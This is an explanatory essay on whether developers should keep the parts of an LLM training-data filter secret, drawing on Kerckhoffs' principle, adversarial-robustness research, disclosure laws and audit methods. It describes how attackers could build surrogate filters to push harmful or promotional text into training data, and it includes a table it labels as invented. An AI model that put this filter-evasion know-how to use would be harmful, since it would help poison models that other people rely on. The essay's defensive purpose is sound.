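Some parts of a filter are much easier to hide or replace than others, so a developer has to decide which parts to keep secret. Cryptographers have debated a similar question since the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

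Kerckhoffs used "the secret part of a system" to mean its tables, dictionaries and devices, not its key. Many people in an army need these to read their orders, so the enemy could capture them in any battle, even if every clerk were honest. He therefore rejected the codebooks that the French army was using. A filter's weights are much like a codebook, because they are a large file that many machines and employees may need and that the developer may use for years.

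Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy captures it, but an army can still keep the design secret. People often misread the principle as a demand for publication. Kerckhoffs did go further in a separate recommendation, where he said the war ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy. He also thought that officers needed to study codebreaking to avoid mistakes that reveal keys.

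Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out the system. He also argued that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. An enemy who doesn't know which type of cipher produced a message can list the possible types, give each a probability, and consider them together with the possible keys.

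By the same reasoning, hiding a filter's classifier type gives little protection. If an outsider thinks four types are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, compared with at least 128 bits for a modern encryption key. If the outsider is 85% sure that the filter uses fastText and gives each of the other three types a 5% chance, the uncertainty is only about 0.85 bits.

### Two tests for a secret

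Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied the principle to machine learning. They were writing about defenses against inputs designed to make a model err. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but it should generally pass two tests:

- **Replaceable:** the defender has an efficient way to generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
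- **Nonextractable:** an attacker who can query the system can't extract any information about the secret.

Random numbers drawn afresh for each input pass both tests, even if everyone knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Outsiders usually can't query a training filter, so for the second test, the table below shows what they could recover from the public pool and a released copy of the data the filter kept.

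| Part of the filter | Can the developer replace it cheaply? | Can an outsider recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, but retraining on the same examples gives nearly the same filter | A close imitation, if the classifier is simple |
| Threshold | Yes, within a narrow range | Approximately, from the keep rate |
| Reference set | No | Some items, if the outsider already has a list of candidates |
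| Labeling prompt | The wording, but not the purpose | Not the wording, but a surrogate can imitate the labels |
| Rule lists | In part | Simple rules often, long blocklists only in part |
| Fresh random draws | Yes, automatically | Only past draws, which don't help to predict new ones |

**Weights.** Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, but it may barely change the filter. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution for a given set of examples, so retraining it on the same examples gives the same weights, whatever the random starting point. A fresh sample from the same reference set and pool changes the weights slightly, but an ideal classifier would still estimate the same ratio, r(x)/p(x). A surrogate for the old filter would therefore be nearly as accurate for the new one.

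A developer can measure how much retraining changes a filter by training a second one on a fresh sample and counting the documents that pass both. If the two filters share 95% of their choices, switching to the new one blocks only about 5% of the ordinary documents that the old one passed. A bigger change requires a different reference set or different features, which can make the trained model worse, as the DCLM comparison of reference sets showed.

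Replacing a filter also does nothing for models already trained. A document that passed the old filter has influenced those models' weights, and the surest way to remove its influence is to train again without it. Kerckhoffs saw a similar limit to changing keys, since a codebreaker who finds a key can immediately read every other message written with it. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. A developer is better placed in one respect, because they can use the new filter to recheck the whole pool, including documents the old filter accepted, before training the next model.

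**Threshold.** A developer can change the threshold quickly, but has to keep roughly the amount of text that trains the best model. If any threshold between the top 8% and the top 12% of the pool would be acceptable, an attacker with an accurate surrogate can aim for the top 8% and pass whichever one the developer picks.

The reference set is the most useful part of the filter to an imitator and the hardest to replace, so the filter's security should not depend on keeping it secret. The developer may have other good reasons to protect it, since publishing patient records, private emails or examples of hazardous text would do harm even if nobody used them to get past a filter. If individual items are sensitive, differential privacy can limit what the filter reveals about each one.

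**Labeling prompt.** Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, although the developer must then relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. If the new prompt describes the same qualities in different words, most labels will probably stay the same. An attacker mainly wants to know which qualities the prompt selects for, and the developer can't change those without changing the filter's purpose.

A simple filter rule, such as a minimum length, is often easy to infer from the documents the filter keeps. A long blocklist is harder to recover in full because some of its terms appear in very few documents. A specialist could still guess many of the terms on a list about dangerous biology, so the stronger reason to withhold the list is that it points non-specialists toward hazardous topics.

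**Fresh random draws.** OpenAI's random rule for GPT-3 used draws that pass both tests, but it would not stop an attacker who could write high-scoring text, because a document with a perfect score always got through. Discarding documents purely at random doesn't help either. Throwing away a random half of the kept set removes half of the attacker's documents and half of everyone else's, so the attacker's share of the training data stays the same.

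### A secret key inside the classifier

Some researchers have tried to build a replaceable key into the classifier. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, used a secret key to scramble the pixels of every image before classifying it. They reported that this worked against well-known attacks on two datasets of small images. The key had to be random, unique to each classifier and, in theory, at least as unpredictable as the image, and the attacker could not have access to the scrambled version.

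The same idea would fail for a filter that scores word counts. Let P be a secret reordering of the vocabulary. A classifier trained on the reordered counts Pf(x) learns the reordered weights Pw, and

(Pw) · (Pf(x)) = w · f(x)

The key changes the order of the numbers in the developer's file but not any document's score or the filter's decisions, so a surrogate built without the key works just as well.

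### The case for secrecy

Much of the evidence against relying on secrecy comes from systems that attackers can query or physically possess. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons why hiding a model's design adds little security. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may reverse engineer a device that runs it. Second, an attacker who can see the model's predictions can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the original. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) gives the example of encrypted DVDs. Every disc has to contain the key so that players can show the film, so an attacker only has to find it.

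A training filter is much less exposed than an online service. If the developer releases no filtered data and no product runs part of the filter, the second test is much easier to pass. An insider can still leak the weights, but this is a smaller risk than one anyone with an internet connection can exploit.

Feedback is also slow. By the time an attacker learns whether the filter kept a page, the developer may be using another filter. The old evidence remains useful if the new filter has the same reference set, so slow feedback protects a developer most when the filter changes substantially between models.

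The developer also benefits from choosing second. Papernot points out that attacks are generally easier when the defender has to commit to an approach first. With web data, the attacker normally commits first by publishing a document, and the developer can then choose a filter. A developer who publishes a filter and keeps using it loses this advantage, because attackers can test their documents against it before posting them.

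An attacker who can't test documents in advance has to post more of them to get the same number through the filter. The extra posts cost money and give website owners more chances to notice the campaign. This is a weaker reason to keep quality filters secret, because perfect knowledge of the Olmo 3 classifier would at most about double how many harmful comments get included.

Pavlovic makes a more general argument for obscurity. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, attackers can study the system freely, while the defender learns nothing about them. He compares this to a card game in which everyone knows how the defender plays and only the cards are hidden. In real conflicts, each side can also study the other's methods and hide its own.

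He illustrates this with a game. An attacker and a defender control territories with borders of equal length and have equal forces to place along them. Each player can see what the other is about to do at any point on a straight line between two places the player controls. A defender who holds a compact, round territory sees nothing outside it, while an attacker who surrounds the territory can see where the defense is weakest. If the defender gives up a little ground and lets the attacker push in, the defender can see the attacker's next moves. In the long run, a defender who starts with enough territory wins.

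A developer could do something similar with web pages. When a suspicious page turns up in the pool, staff could study how its author tried to get past the safety filter, add similar pages to the filter's examples, and keep the discovery secret. If the developer announced which pages it had caught, their authors would know what to change.

The game is weak evidence for keeping a filter secret. Its attacker takes every bait, which Pavlovic acknowledges is a simplification. He also thinks reverse engineering usually works too well for defenders to rely on hidden code, and later in the paper he looks for systems that would be hard to attack even if everyone could read the code. Developers could learn from suspicious pages in the same way with a published filter if they kept their findings private.

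Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) criticize obscurity in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they agree that hiding how a system works can make its weaknesses harder to find. They also note that people game a metric once they know it affects important decisions, and they know of no good parallel in security research. A quality score is such a metric. If a leading developer published its scoring model, companies that want chatbots to mention their products would have a reason to write text that scores well, and so would attackers.

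### False confidence and unchecked claims

Hall and colleagues object mainly to systems that rely chiefly on secrecy for protection. Secrecy can give a developer false confidence, and hiding a flaw doesn't stop others from finding it. A developer who expects nobody to learn the filter's details may never test it against writers who know them, and so not discover how much its safety depends on secrecy.

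Secrecy also keeps away people who might find flaws and report them. NIST, the US standards agency, requires public descriptions of the candidates in its cryptography competitions so that outside experts can try to break them. But Hall and colleagues note that openness improves security only if people study the system and its developers promptly fix what they find. Fixing a training filter is slow because the correction reaches users only with the next model, and developers can't recall open weights they have already released.

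Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after allowing time for a fix. For a training filter, the delay might have to last until the developer has trained and released a new model. Hall and colleagues don't ask for disclosure of every detail, so their argument is compatible with a private classifier if outsiders have some other way to examine what it does.

A claim that a filter makes a model safer is hard to check if the developer withholds everything about the filter. For example, readers can't tell from OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss whether the CBRN filter made any difference. The similar biology scores of gpt-oss and o4-mini don't show whether it did, because the filter may have removed too little, the model may have learned the same facts from other documents, or the tests may have depended on other skills.

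Outside tests can show that a filter protects less than its developers hoped. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, kept data about dangerous pathogens out of its training set. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests of the model by researchers from Princeton, Scale AI and other organizations, who found that harmful knowledge may persist in its hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. Such a test requires access to the model and a clear account of what the developers removed, but not a copy of a private classifier.

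A developer can publish evidence about a safety filter's effects without publishing the parts that would help an imitator. Chen and colleagues did so for their CBRN filter by reporting its effect on test scores. A developer could also report the share of documents removed and the share of hazardous test documents that the filter caught. These figures would help readers judge a safety claim while giving an attacker almost no help in writing a document that passes the filter.

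### What the law requires

Disclosure laws leave most of these choices to the developer. Besides its vague requirement about illegal content, the European Union's template for training-data summaries requires developers to list the main data sources and their approximate size. Developers that scrape the web also have to name the top 10% of domains by content scraped, though small companies can give a shorter list.

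The list of domains may reveal a little about a filter. If a website is prominent in Common Crawl but missing from the list, the developer may have filtered it out. But its owner may have blocked the developer's crawler, or the developer may have got its pages from a public dataset, and the template treats public datasets separately. The list also doesn't show which pages of a website passed the filter.

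California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. Developers must also say whether and why they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data. A developer could satisfy this last requirement by stating that it removes low-quality and harmful text. The law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, but it doesn't require developers to disclose a filter's weights, threshold, prompt or rules.

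Voluntary measures of openness can require equally little detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on openness, gave Anthropic a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data. The score relied on a passage describing a proprietary mix of public web text, data from other companies and contractors, users' data and data generated by Anthropic. An outsider couldn't build a useful surrogate from that description.

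### Outside audits of private data

An auditor can examine private data without receiving a copy. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this approach in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, worked with EleutherAI, a research group that played the part of an AI developer with a private dataset. The procedure had five steps:

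1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but no private content.
2. The evaluator wrote a program to analyze the data and tested it on the mock version.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and sent the evaluator a summary.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. It also included private documents from Britain's AI Security Institute about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator searched for the agents' names using a standard method that gives more weight to rare words. Precision is the share of search results that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

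| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The trial showed that an outsider can get useful answers about private data without reading it. The search missed between a fifth and two fifths of the relevant documents. EleutherAI could calculate this because it knew which documents were relevant, but the host of a real training set usually wouldn't know. An evaluator therefore has to measure a search method's accuracy on other data beforehand.

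The organizations also left unsolved the important problem of how the evaluator can know that the host ran the program as agreed, on the promised data. A dishonest developer could run the program on a cleaner dataset and return the results as if they came from the promised one.

An audit of a filter could follow the same procedure. An auditor would submit texts by different groups of writers, and the developer would run them through the real filter and return only each group's keep rate. Bias auditors care most about whether the filter keeps some groups' writing more often than others', and these rates would show that more reliably than a surrogate would.

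The answers would reveal little about the weights. If the auditor submits 1,000 documents at a time and learns only how many passed, each answer has 1,001 possible values, so it contains at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). Twenty answers contain at most 200 bits, far too few to determine a million weights. But an auditor could submit 1,000 copies of one harmful text and learn whether it passes, so the developer would want to inspect the documents first.

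That inspection is a problem for the auditor, because a developer who sees the test documents could adjust the filter to treat them well. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of private AI systems, argues that both sides need privacy and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. A third party could hold the filter and the test documents, but both sides would have to trust it.

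Developers can also give different readers different amounts of detail. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), about the company's protections against CBRN misuse, is a redacted version of a longer internal document. Anthropic removed proprietary information, information that could help attackers and some unfinished analysis. A developer could redact its description of a filter in the same way and mark the reason for each omission, so that readers could tell which details were withheld for security and which for commercial reasons. But they would still have to trust the developer's account of what it left out.

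### Reviewing a planned release

A developer planning to release filtered data can estimate beforehand how much the release would reveal about the filter. The review should measure what the planned release adds to material that is already public:

1. List everything about the filter that is already public. This includes papers, earlier datasets, published classifiers, legally required summaries and products that run part of the filter.
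2. Give this material, and nothing else, to a team that has not worked on the filter. Ask the team to build the best surrogate it can.
3. Add the exact files planned for release and have the team build another surrogate.
4. Compare both surrogates with the real filter at the same keep rate. Use ordinary pages, text from any groups an auditor might ask about, and harmful text that the team has revised to get past the filter.
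5. Repeat the comparison for a release that contains only kept-or-dropped labels and for one that includes scores.
6. Choose a version whose benefits justify the additional exposure.

Here are invented results for a safety-minded developer whose filter keeps 10% of its pool. The last column gives the share of the team's revised harmful documents that passed the real filter.

| What the team has | Share of the filter's choices that the surrogate also keeps | Kappa | Harmful documents that pass |
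|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | 45% | 0.39 | 20% |
| Public material and labels | 70% | 0.67 | 25% |
| Public material, labels and scores | 95% | 0.94 | 60% |
| The filter itself | 100% | 1 | 65% |

Releasing the labels would raise the pass rate by 5 percentage points, and adding the scores would raise it by another 35. The developer could reasonably publish the labels and withhold the scores, because publishing the scores would expose the filter much as leaked scores exposed Proofpoint's. It could also test a compromise, such as rounding the scores to a few broad bands. If public material alone had given a pass rate of 60%, withholding the scores would protect very little, and the developer would do better to improve the filter.

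The review can easily understate the risk. The team may have less time or skill than an outside attacker, or may rely on methods that suit other filters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that developers who have worked hard on a defense are too ready to believe it works, and that the failure of standard attacks is weak evidence that it does. Testers have to ask why the defense might stop an existing attack and then design one that avoids the obstacle. A successful surrogate proves that a release reveals information about the filter, but the team may fail to build one only because it missed a better method.

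It can also overstate the risk if team members have heard about the filter from colleagues or can repeatedly submit documents to the filter while building the surrogate. The developer should keep the real filter's results from the team until they have finished the surrogate and the harmful documents.

Random test documents can miss rare weaknesses. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one kind of harmful page that makes up 1 in 10,000 documents. A random sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing no such page, since 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. An attacker who discovers the weakness can make every page exploit it, so the rarity of such pages on the ordinary web gives no protection.

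Several releases together can also reveal more than the review of each one suggests. If a developer publishes the top 10% of a pool one year and the top 20% the next, an outsider can divide the pool into three quality bands. Since each release might add only a few points to the pass rate, the developer should compare the planned release with what was public before its first release, as well as with what is public now.

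Finally, reconstruction methods may improve after a release. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and public bodies once published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, before researchers showed that they could identify people in them. Organizations became more careful, but they couldn't undo the publication. A developer who withholds a filter's scores this year can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are public.
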